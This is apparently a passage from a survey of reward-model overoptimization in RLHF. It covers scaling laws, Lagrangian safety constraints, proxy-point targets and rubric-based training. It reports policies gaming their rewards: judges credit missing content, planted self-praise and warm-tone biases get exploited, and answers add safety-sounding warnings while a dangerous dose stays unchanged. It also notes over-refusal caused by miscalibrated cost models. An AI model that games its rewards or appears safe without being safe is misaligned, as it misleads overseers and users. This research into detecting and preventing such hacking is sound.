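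Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

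The gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the change:

picking the best of n answers: d × (α − β·d)
reinforcement learning: d × (α − β·log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β the later decline (this β isn't the KL penalty setting). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the first curve peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues fitted that formula to data with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

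Larger proxy models and more training data made the decline milder, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training, though its gold score peaked at about the same KL divergence from the starting model. A KL penalty worked like stopping early and didn't raise the gold score at a given KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. If longer answers were better in the training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra text has stopped helping. The error then depends on what the policy does, contrary to the noise model's assumption.

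### What later work confirmed and changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Correcting for length didn't fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

Collecting fresh feedback and retraining the reward model helps, but each round helps less than the one before, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). Gao and colleagues had predicted this with a formula in which splitting the same training into k rounds adds β·d·log k, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four.

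Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly with

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. Beyond a K of about log M, further optimisation adds risk without adding gain. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%.

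The tests used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with up to 4 billion. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gains with clean labels and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. But log M without the square root fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain. The tests also involved selecting or reweighting existing answers, not training a policy.

Quality doesn't always rise and then fall, either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that overstates the quality of every answer by the same amount still ranks them perfectly. Other errors can make quality fall from the start. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model's accuracy on 84 test questions was 50% after 15 training steps, 44% after 30 and 33% after 45, while the proxy reward rose. The KL divergence was still below 0.01, so a limit on KL would probably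 not have helped. By the end of training, the model cited more sources and used more legal jargon, but its accuracy on a larger test had dropped by 43 percentage points.

### Rare, very large errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as that value increases, so extreme values are far more common than in a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average reward, however high, with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model.

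Suppose one answer in a billion gets a score of 10,000 by mistake. If training raises its probability to one in a thousand, the average reward rises by about 10, but the KL divergence from the original model is only 0.013. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a change with the same KL divergence could raise the average by at most 0.16. A KL penalty of ordinary strength would hardly discourage the model from exploiting the mistake, and 99.9% of its answers would be no better than before.

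Large errors also limit how strict a minimum can usefully be. The table uses the noise model again, with an error standard deviation of 1. In the last column, a bug in the judge also adds 10 points to one answer in a thousand, chosen at random.

| Proxy minimum | Average true value of passing answers | With the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.66 |
| 4 | 2.21 | 1.55 |
| 5 | 2.68 | 0.45 |
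| 6 | 3.15 | 0.04 |

With a minimum of 6, nearly every answer that passes does so because of the bug. Over this range, the bug has an effect similar to that of a heavy-tailed error, although it isn't strictly heavy-tailed because it always adds the same amount. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are independent and heavy-tailed enough compared with the true values, the average true value of passing answers returns to the starting average as the minimum rises. If the errors are independent and have very light tails, the average true value can keep rising without limit.

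The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails, and a search for token sequences with extreme rewards found no rewards large enough to cause this failure. Kwa and colleagues think the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiments happened instead because the errors depended on true quality. In their example, only mediocre answers are scored with error, so the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre answers even when the tails are light.

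### Traits that nobody scores

A trait left out of the reward has no proxy at all. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several traits and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. More of any trait is better, but the traits compete for limited resources. The robot raises its score on the incomplete objective until it is as close to the maximum as the resources allow.

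If this process settles on a final state, every omitted trait ends at its lowest possible level, because the robot can always use the remaining resources to raise its reward. This can still be an acceptable trade, but it becomes a disaster if raising any trait eventually uses resources worth more than the gain and an omitted trait can fall low enough to do serious harm. The person can then end up below any level of well-being they name in advance.

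Their example is a content feed with four traits: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. The best feed has a level of 5 on each trait, for a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, and no trait can fall below zero, those two end at 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1. The total may still rise early in training.

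The theorem describes the end of optimisation and doesn't show when losses begin. It also depends on competition between traits. Correct spelling, for instance, barely competes with accuracy, so leaving spelling out may do no harm. But competition can be hard to see in ordinary test results. In *CriticHack* (2026), robots succeeded at their tasks more often as training went on, while a specific failure that the reward missed became more common.

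Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The robot could keep the omitted traits constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This resembles the breeders' restricted index, but breeders know which traits they are protecting, and here the list of omitted traits may be long and unknown. Or the person could regularly revise the objective to include the traits that matter most at that point. This guarantees improvement if the robot wastes no resources and changes things slowly enough between revisions. Combining the two remedies gives the best possible outcome in their model.

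Holmstrom and Milgrom had made a related argument about employees in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). One example is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills, which the tests didn't measure. In the model, the burden of work depends on the total attention the worker gives to all tasks, so a stronger reward for one task draws attention from the others. The harder it is to measure the other tasks, the weaker the reward for the measured task should be, and sometimes a fixed wage is best.

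This gives developers a reason to reduce the weight on helpfulness when safety is hard to measure. The analogy is limited because employers can give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, while a single answer has to be both helpful and safe. A teacher on a fixed wage may also care about the students, but a policy trained with weak rewards mostly keeps the starting model's habits, so reducing the weight works only if those habits are good.

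*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) draws a broader parallel with contracts, which parties often leave incomplete and plan to renegotiate when they know more. The person in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model revises the objective in much the same way.

### What thresholds can do about proxy errors

A maximum removes the reward for extreme scores. For the answer that scored 10,000 by mistake, a maximum of 5 reduces the gain from exploiting the mistake to 0.005, down from 10. A KL penalty of strength 1 subtracts 0.013, which is now more than the gain.

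Whether a maximum is worth having against the 10-point bug depends on how much exploiting the bug harms the answers. With the same KL penalty, the best policy uses the bug in 96% of its answers without a maximum and in 0.8% with a maximum of 3. If the bug only inflates scores, the maximum slightly lowers the average true value, from 1.00 to 0.85, because it also stops rewarding real quality above 3. But if exploiting the bug also makes an answer 2 points worse, the maximum raises the average from −0.50 to 0.83.

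The maximum should be close to the proxy point, the score at which true quality peaks. If it is much higher, the policy can still raise its reward by exploiting the proxy's errors beyond that point. A maximum also has a drawback when extreme values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would ignore huge gains and losses if its reward were capped.

A minimum adds an incentive to raise one proxy score until the answer passes. Suppose safety has a weight of 0.2 and the developer subtracts 2 points for each point below the minimum. Raising the safety score by 0.1 then earns 0.22 below the minimum and 0.02 above it, which is 11 times as much for a failing answer. The policy could earn this by removing a dangerous dose, or by adding a warning that raises the judge's score but leaves the dose unchanged. Training reinforces whichever the policy finds first.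 The extra incentive ends once answers pass, even if they only look safe.

Neither a minimum nor a maximum protects a trait that nobody scores. In the content feed, a maximum of 5 on both revenue and engagement would leave enough resources for diversity and well-being to reach 5 too, which is the best possible feed. But the reward would be the same if diversity and well-being were both zero. A minimum of 7 on both revenue and engagement would be worse, since it would leave enough resources for only about 1 point each of diversity and well-being.

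A developer who can't score a trait can still have people check samples of answers for it during training.

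## How are minimums and maximums enforced on the average over training?

In constrained reinforcement learning, a developer sets a minimum for the policy's average safety score, and training adjusts the weight on safety until the policy meets it, so the developer doesn't have to find the right weight by trial and error. Because the minimum applies only to the average, the policy can still give some very bad answers. The score is also usually a proxy for safety.

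### How a multiplier finds the weight

Let J be the policy's average helpfulness and S its average safety. The developer wants to

maximise J while keeping S ≥ m,

where m is the minimum. The training algorithm needs a single number, so it works with the Lagrangian, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange:

L = J + μ × (S − m), with μ ≥ 0

Here μ is the Lagrange multiplier. Training changes the policy to raise L and changes the multiplier to lower it. If average safety is below the minimum, raising μ lowers L, so the multiplier grows and safety counts for more. If average safety is above the minimum, the multiplier shrinks. After each batch of answers, the update is

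new μ = max(0, μ + step × (m − S)).

Suppose the minimum for average safety is 0.8, the step is 1 and the multiplier is 0.5. A batch that averages 0.70 falls short by 0.10, so the multiplier rises to 0.60. If the next batch averages 0.85, the multiplier falls to 0.55. If safety then stayed at 0.85, the multiplier would reach zero after 11 more batches, and the minimum would stop affecting training.

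A maximum works the same way with the signs reversed. For a limit d on average harm H, the Lagrangian is J − μ × (H − d), and the multiplier μ rises while average harm exceeds the limit. Each constraint has its own multiplier.

While μ stays fixed, training maximizes J + μS, because μ × m is the same for every policy. Setting a minimum on the average is therefore a way of choosing a weight, as with the restricted index in breeding, where each minimum corresponded to a higher value for the protected trait.

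### Safe RLHF

Safe RLHF (2023) applied this method to chatbots. It trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. The policy maximises average helpfulness, with the usual KL penalty, while a multiplier keeps average cost below a limit.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) tested the resulting model in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, which develops a rival method. Human experts confirmed that at least 714 of its answers to 1,000 prompts were safe. On XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones containing alarming words, people judged that it correctly answered or refused 400.

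Pandit and colleagues found more problems with the cost model. Safe RLHF trains it on comparisons between answers as well as on labels of each answer as safe or unsafe. When two answers are both harmless, a comparison still pushes up the cost of the slightly less safe one. Five answers to a prompt have five labels but form ten pairs, and the ratio of pairs to labels grows with the number of answers. In a worked example, the comparisons push an answer labeled safe into the unsafe range.

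The cost model also seemed to react to individual words. It gave a harm score of 0.80 to an answer that told a novelist to have a character call a locksmith. An error like this affects the multiplier as well as the answer. If the cost model overstates every answer's harm by 0.1, the effect on training is the same as making the limit 0.1 stricter, and the policy may refuse harmless requests.

### What an average hides

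Suppose harm runs from 0 to 1 and the limit on average harm is 0.1. A policy that does full harm in one answer out of twenty and none in the rest has an average of 0.05, which is within the limit. The multiplier falls to zero, so training no longer penalizes the harmful answers. The limit would allow up to one fully harmful answer in ten.

The harmful answers may also all be about the same subject. If medical questions make up 5% of the prompts, the policy could answer every one of them harmfully and still average 0.05. The average also depends on which prompts the developer uses. A policy that meets the limit on ordinary prompts may exceed it on jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a model's safety training.

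One remedy is to constrain how often answers fail instead of their average score. In the toothache example, a minimum of 0.5 on average safety allowed the dangerous answer 43% of the time. If instead at most 1% of answers may score below 0.5, the policy can give the dangerous answer at most 1% of the time. The multiplier is then updated from a noisy count, since a batch of 500 answers with a true failure rate of 1% will often contain from three to seven failures. Updating the multiplier in small steps helps because it averages the noise over many batches.

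Another remedy is to give each subject its own limit and multiplier. This stops safe recipe answers from making up for dangerous medical ones. However, a batch of 64 prompts might include only three medical questions, too few to measure that subject reliably.

### A fixed penalty instead of a multiplier

Pandit and colleagues replace the multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when average harm exceeds the limit. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

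J − λ × max(0, H − d),

where λ is a constant. This has the same shape as the penalty for a single answer below a minimum, but it applies to the average.

The penalty also limits how badly the best policy can break the rule. Suppose average helpfulness always lies between 0 and 1. A policy that respects the limit has no penalty, so a policy that breaks the limit can beat it only if the extra helpfulness is greater than the penalty. The extra helpfulness is at most 1, so for the best policy, λ × (H − d) can't be more than 1. With λ = 20 and a limit of d = 0.1, its average harm H can be at most 0.15. This assumes that training finds the best policy, which nobody can guarantee for a large neural network.

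The word "certifiable" in the title refers to this bound on the average, not to individual answers. In the toothache example, a fixed penalty of 1 for each point below an average safety of 0.5 would allow the dangerous answer as often as the minimum did. Pandit and colleagues say they avoided enforcing the limit on every answer because training would then depend on the single worst violation, which would make it brittle.

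A middle option is to apply the penalty to each answer's excess and average the results. For the policy that does full harm once in twenty answers, the average excess over 0.1 is 0.9/20, or 0.045, so training would still discourage those answers. The CS-RLHF formula applies no penalty to the same policy.

CS-RLHF also replaces the cost model with a classifier trained on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe. The table compares the two finished models.

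| Test | Safe RLHF | CS-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to 120 jailbreak prompts, according to CS-RLHF's cost model | 22 | 106 |
| Correct responses to 450 XSTest prompts, according to people | 400 | 416 |
| Times people found its answer less harmful (1,172 prompts, 40 ties) | 455 | 677 |
| Times people found its answer more helpful (1,172 prompts, 67 ties) | 503 | 602 |

The measured gap on jailbreak prompts is probably larger than the real one, because the cost model that scored the answers is the one CS-RLHF used in training. People also preferred CS-RLHF, but by a much smaller margin. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the fixed penalty, since the new cost model could account for most of it.

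### Allowing for measurement error

If a policy's measured safety is exactly at the minimum, its true average is about as likely to be below the minimum as above it. High-confidence constraints therefore require a margin between the measured average and the limit. Suppose a model's average harm, scored from 0 to 1, must be at most 0.1, and a developer scores 1,000 new answers from the finished model. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 0.04 at 95% confidence, so the measured average must be about 0.06 or lower. With only 100 answers, the margin is about 0.12, so even a measured average of zero would not be enough.

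This margin accounts for chance in which answers the developer samples, but not for the judge's mistakes. Chittepu and colleagues (2025) studied high-confidence constraints for training on human feedback. In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, Latham and Moharrami (2026) calculate how errors in a reward model learned from comparisons affect a minimum on the average. One version of their method subtracts a margin for these errors so that the policy meets the true minimum with high probability.

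The guarantee assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the developer already knows, and that the algorithm can calculate exact averages over all possible answers. Latham and Moharrami acknowledge that these are strong assumptions for a model that writes free text, and that their error bound doesn't automatically apply to neural reward models trained in the usual way.

They also point out that an absolute minimum needs scores with a fixed zero, which comparisons within a prompt can't provide. The problem is milder for averages than for single answers, because the prompts' unknown constants combine into one number. In the earlier example, the constants were −1.4 for the toothache question and +1.0 for the pasta recipe. If both prompts are equally common, the average shifts by −0.2, and lowering a minimum from 0.5 to 0.3 corrects for it. But if toothache questions become three-quarters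 of the prompts, the shift is −0.8 and the developer has to correct the minimum again. Measuring the policy against the starting model avoids the problem here too.

### Why the final model can break the rule

Ordinary multiplier updates often guarantee only that the average over all of training approaches the best solution. A developer releases a single model, usually the last, which may be far from that average.

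In the toothache example, with a minimum of 0.5 on average safety and no KL penalty, the dangerous answer A and the sensible answer B get the same reward when the multiplier is 0.086. A gets more reward when the multiplier is lower, and B gets more when it is higher. Suppose the policy switches completely to whichever answer gets more reward. While it gives only A, average safety is 0.1 and each update raises the multiplier by 0.4 times the step size. While it gives only B, average safety is 0.8 and each update lowers the multiplier by 0.3 times the step size. Over a long run, these changes balance when the policy gives A in three updates out of seven. Average safety over training then meets the minimum exactly, but the final model gives either only the dangerous answer or only the sensible one.

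A KL penalty makes the policy change more gradually, but the swings can continue if the steps are large. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives an example with two possible answers. One has a reward of 1 and a safety score of −0.7, and the other has a reward of 0 and a safety score of 0.3. Average safety must be at least zero, so the policy can give the first answer at most 30% of the time. The best policy gives it exactly 30% of the time, as does the reference model. Ordinary updates with a KL penalty and a step of 0.6 never settled on this policy.

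Their remedy is to predict where the constraint is heading. Instead of the latest shortfall, the multiplier update uses

2 × latest shortfall − previous shortfall.

In the first example of this section, safety rose from 0.70 to 0.85 with a minimum of 0.8, so the shortfall went from 0.10 to −0.05. The formula gives −0.20, the shortfall there would be if safety rose by the same amount again, to 1.00. The multiplier therefore drops from 0.60 to 0.40 instead of 0.55, which reduces the pressure before safety overshoots. (In their language-model experiment, Li and colleagues apply the correction to the logarithm of the multiplier, which keeps it positive.)

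With this kind of correction, the final policy provably approaches the best one when the algorithm can set the probability of every answer directly. For neural networks, the proof guarantees only that the final policy gets close to the best one, with a gap that depends on the errors in each update. The proof also requires that some policy exceed every minimum.

When Li and colleagues tested a model with 7 billion parameters, the corrected updates met the safety constraint with competitive rewards, while ordinary updates ended with worse safety. But they deliberately chose large steps that would make the ordinary method unstable, so the test shows that the correction helps when training is unstable, not that carefully tuned training needs it. A simpler safeguard is to return to an earlier saved copy of the model that meets the minimum.

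### Constraints that stop at the proxy point

The constraints described so far keep a trait from falling too low or harm from rising too high. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used constraints to counter over-optimisation. They wanted training to raise each reward only to its proxy point, the value at which true quality peaks. As far as they knew, this was the first study of over-optimisation in a reward that combines several reward models.

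They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on DailyDialog, a collection of conversations between people. The model read part of a conversation, wrote the next line, and received two automatic rewards based on how that line compared with the one a person had written. METEOR measures how well the words, synonyms and phrasing match. The intent score is 1 if a classifier puts both lines in the same category, such as "question" or "inform", and 0 otherwise.

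Like Gao and colleagues, Moskovitz and colleagues used an automatic measure in place of human ratings. It averaged six metrics, three for similarity to the human line and three for the variety of the text. They chose these metrics so that optimising either reward too far would lower the average, and say that they were not trying to model human preferences. The experiment can therefore test ways of preventing over-optimisation, but it provides little evidence about how often over-optimisation happens or whether people would notice it.

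To find the proxy points, they trained models on one reward at a time with no KL penalty. In both cases, the quality measure rose and then fell. They then fitted a curved surface to the data from all these runs to model quality as a function of both rewards. The surface's highest point was at a METEOR score of 0.23 and an intent score of 0.48, which differed from the peaks they found for each reward separately.

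A simple formula shows why the peaks can move. Suppose two rewards have scores a and b, and true quality is a + b − (a² + b² + ab)/2. If training on the first reward alone also raises b by half as much as a, quality peaks when a is 0.86. By symmetry, if only the second reward is trained, quality peaks when b is 0.86. But across all combinations, quality is highest when both scores are 0.67, because a high score on one reward makes further gains on the other less valuable. A developer who tested the rewards separately would set both thresholds too high.

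### Minimums, maximums and exact targets

Moskovitz and colleagues compared five training methods, all based on PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. "Closeness" in the table means a low KL divergence from the starting model.

| Method | What training maximises | Condition on each reward | Final quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Weighted sum, with a KL penalty | None | Below μ-PPO |
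| PPO-SAT | Closeness to both proxy points, with fixed weights | None | Below μ-PPO |
| μ-PPO | Closeness to the starting model | At least its proxy point | Second best |
| All-PPO | Weighted sum | At most its proxy point | Below μ-PPO |
| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the starting model | Exactly its proxy point | Best, by a small margin |

The minimums in μ-PPO also work partly as maximums. Once a reward reaches its minimum, raising it further has no benefit and usually moves the policy away from the starting model. But if two rewards are related, training on one can raise the other past its proxy point. The intent score rose too far under μ-PPO, which may explain why exact targets did slightly better. In ξ-PPO, a multiplier can become negative, so training lowers a reward that is above its target.

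Maximums alone kept both rewards below their proxy points but produced worse results. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to instability and show a run in which the multipliers and rewards swing widely. All-PPO also has a different objective from the other two constrained methods, since it pushes the rewards up while the constraints hold them down. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that maximums are worse than minimums in general. A method that maximised closeness to the untrained model and had only maximums would be pointless, because that model would already be a perfect solution.

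The comparison with ordinary PPO was reasonably fair. Moskovitz and colleagues used ten runs to choose PPO's fixed weights, the same number they used to find the proxy points, and then ran each method with five random seeds. When they trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long, ξ-PPO was more stable. This is an advantage because the best fixed weights depend on how long training lasts, which a developer may not know in advance.

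The experiment limited the size of the multipliers to keep training stable. μ-PPO converts each multiplier to a number between 0 and 1 and uses it as the weight on that multiplier's reward. The weight on closeness, the main goal, is 2 minus the sum of the two reward weights. If one reward is far too low and the other is fine, their weights might be nearly 1 and 0, leaving about 1 for closeness. A single violated constraint can therefore never count for more than closeness, however long the violation lasts. That may be acceptable for a METEOR score, but a safety minimum would need a multiplier that can keep growing.

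### How accurate do the thresholds have to be?

Setting both targets 10% too low or 10% too high reduced final quality. With low targets, the model improved faster at first, because it reached them early and could then move back towards the starting model, but its quality levelled off sooner. With high targets, training put little weight on staying close to the starting model and pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful. Proxy points from the combined surface also worked better than those from separate runs.

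An error of 10% is large compared with the range of scores. In the runs that located the intent proxy point, the plotted scores range only from about 0.44 to 0.50, so a target of 0.53 is outside that range. The result shows that badly wrong thresholds do harm, but smaller errors may matter less.

Finding the thresholds took ten training runs, so Moskovitz and colleagues also tried adjusting them during a single run with the Nelder–Mead method, a search that doesn't need gradients. For two rewards, the method keeps three pairs of thresholds, which form a triangle when plotted. The policy trains towards each pair in turn, and the developer measures true quality at each one. The method then replaces the worst pair with its reflection on the other side of the line between the other two.

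Suppose the three pairs of METEOR and intent targets are (0.20, 0.44), (0.22, 0.46) and (0.18, 0.48), and the first gives the lowest quality. The midpoint of the other two is (0.20, 0.47), so the next pair to test is (0.20, 0.50). If that pair is very good, the method tests a point further in the same direction. If it is poor, the method tests a point closer to the middle, and if that fails too, it shrinks the triangle formed by the three pairs towards the best pair.

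The search started near the untrained model's scores, because other starting points led to targets that the model could not reach, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score. Each pair of targets could use at most an eighth of the total training steps. If the search proposed a pair within 5% of an earlier one, it reused the earlier quality measurement.

The search reached good quality in one run of 256,000 steps, while ten ordinary runs take 1.28 million in total. Some runs found the best point on the surface, but at least one stopped at a lower peak. Moskovitz and colleagues caution that the range of achievable thresholds was small, so the first triangle could easily have included a good pair by chance. The search would also need more measurements with more rewards, since ten rewards require 11 starting combinations.

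Every version of the method needs some way to measure true quality. A developer can run an automatic metric as often as necessary, but one who relies on doctors would have to collect new ratings for each pair of thresholds. Noisy ratings could also send the search in the wrong direction.

### A re-test with a learned reward model

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested exact targets in a more realistic setting. They trained Alpaca-7B on learned proxy reward models with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They used a reward model with about 8 billion parameters to label the proxies' training data and to measure true quality. To set the target, they ran ordinary PPO several times, noted the proxy score at which true quality began to fall in each run, and used the lowest of these scores.

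The method kept the proxy reward close to its target, but true quality still changed. Answer length also varied unpredictably, more than with any other method tested. Dai and colleagues conclude that the proxy score alone may not be enough to tell when over-optimisation starts.

The result may be due more to the training procedure than to proxy points. In theory, only one policy reaches a given average score while staying as close as possible to the starting model. An ordinary KL penalty with a suitable β would produce the same policy, so with only one reward, setting an exact target is just another way of choosing β. If true quality kept changing while the proxy score stayed level, training had probably not settled on that policy.

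Dai and colleagues were also testing a rival method, and they changed how the multiplier worked because their training runs had fewer steps. They used a single reward model, so their re-test doesn't address the original finding about combining rewards. Still, a method is of limited use if it works only when training settles perfectly, and the larger model is closer than GPT-2 to what developers train.

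Their own method penalises tokens that would be very unlikely in the reward model's training data, instead of limiting the proxy score. In three training runs, the proxy agreed with the larger reward model on 72% to 76% of comparisons when answers contained no such tokens, but on only 58% to 62% when they did. A maximum on the proxy score treats two answers with the same score alike, even if the proxy is much less reliable for one of them. A developer who sets a target at the proxy point should therefore keep measuring true quality after the policy reaches it.

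## How do trained models exploit rewards built from many criteria?

A rubric with 30 criteria gives a policy 30 ways to earn points, some of them easier than writing a better answer. A policy can earn points it doesn't deserve for three reasons. The judge may credit something that isn't in the answer. The rubric may omit something that matters, so the policy loses nothing by getting it wrong. Or the formula that combines the criteria may let several easy successes make up for a critical failure.

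These failures look alike in training logs, because in each case the reward rises while the answers get worse. Telling them apart takes experiments that change one thing at a time.

### Judges that credit missing content

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. In each subject, they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policy's answers to 300 test questions. The panel used the same rubrics and formula as the training judge, so any difference between their scores comes from the judging.

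At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had started to credit since the previous checkpoint. They calculated the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Subject | Criteria wrongly credited before training | New credits the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
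| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 4.8% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The rising share of wrong credits among new ones under the weak judge may exaggerate the change in the policy's behaviour. If real improvements run out, the same number of wrong credits makes up a larger share of the new ones. But other measures also got worse later in training. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's score kept rising. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then fell to 27.7. The policy trained with the stronger judge reached 31.9 and stayed close to that score.

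A larger policy didn't solve the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical training with the weak judge on models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. The panel scored these models higher, but the rejected share of new credits again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

They also sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the judge's mistake. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. For example, a criterion might require both a maximum dose and a warning about other products that contain the same drug, and the judge might credit an answer that gives only the dose. In 35%, the judge inferred a statement or a reason that the answer never gave. In 29%, it accepted something on the same topic in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but the three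 types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

*MetaRubric* (2026) describes a related mistake called vacuous credit, in which a judge gives a high score to empty assurances or generic safety advice even when the required content is missing. An answer could therefore meet a safety minimum just by sounding careful.

Developers who can't afford a panel may still be able to tell when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and measured the probability the same policy assigned to those answers without the rubric. Even the untrained model scored 0.75 on the medical questions with the rubric, so these answers are a good target. As training improves the policy, it should become more likely to write them without the rubric. In each run, this measure had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps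 of it. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so developers could not have used it to decide when to stop.

### Biases planted on purpose

Real judges have many biases at once, and researchers rarely know when a policy starts to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this difficulty by planting one known bias in each training run. The reward was

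judge's ordinary score + 0.5 × bonus,

where the bonus is 1 if a second judge finds the planted feature and 0 otherwise. An answer that gets half marks and has the feature therefore earns as much as a perfect answer without it. The features were certain words, a warm tone, self-praise and a fixed layout.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on following instructions and answering health questions, using Qwen3.5-27B for both judges. They counted exploitation as starting at the step when the bonus had clearly raised the average reward and the feature had become common among the top-scoring answers. The benchmark in the table is IFBench for instructions and HealthBench for health.

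| Task | Planted feature | Exploitation began at step | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | None | – | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Fixed layout | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 23.7 |
| Health | None | – | 47.4 |
| Health | Warm tone | 68 | 43.2 |
| Health | Certain words | 91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 |

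The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight combinations. It never adopted the warm tone on instructions or the fixed layout on health questions, perhaps because it rarely produced them there by chance. Self-praise took longest to appear but did the most damage on both tasks, so a run that looks fine after 400 steps can still go badly wrong.

Wang and colleagues argue that a policy finds a bias sooner if the feature already tends to occur in good answers, because ordinary training then reinforces the feature along with the good answers. In the first 60 steps, warm closings were about equally common in successful and unsuccessful health answers, while the odds of self-praise were only about half as high in successful ones. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on six runs and depends on the period measured. In the two runs where they also report the first 30 steps, the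 order reverses. The fixed layout was more strongly associated with success than the planted words, yet the policy exploited the layout 210 steps later than the words.

Once exploitation began, the feature's frequency usually rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The fixed layout spread more slowly. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B could produce that layout only 66% of the time, compared with 95% or more for the other features.

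The size of the bonus mostly affected when exploitation began. For the planted words on health questions, exploitation began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0. Reducing the weight on an exploitable criterion may therefore delay exploitation without preventing it.

The researchers also built a detector, a language-model agent that reads the training logs but can't see the bonus or the ordinary score separately. It compares early and late answers, guesses what the policy is exploiting, and then searches for the step at which that behaviour increased sharply. The best version detected exploitation in all six runs, and its estimate of that step was off by 20 steps on average. General-purpose coding agents also detected all six but located the increase less accurately. Simple monitors that looked at a few answers from each of 16 steps, without comparing steps,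 missed three of the six.

The detector costs about five cents per run, so it seems worth using. However, the comparison included only runs with exploitation, so it doesn't show how often the detector raises false alarms. The detector's explanations were also less reliable than its dates. In the warm-tone run, for example, the best version attributed the problem to padding with commentary.

### Criteria that nobody wrote

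Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with the medical policy trained by the stronger judge. For 500 questions, the panel compared the trained model's answers with the original model's, once using the rubric and once without it. In 304 of the 432 comparisons with no tie, the panel preferred the trained model's answer when using the rubric and the original model's answer when judging without it.

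Without the rubric, the panel rated the trained model 1.1 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.9 points lower for factual accuracy, 1.1 lower for relevance and 2.9 lower for conciseness. The gap may be wider because the panel was instructed to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but people who value thoroughness might have judged some comparisons differently.

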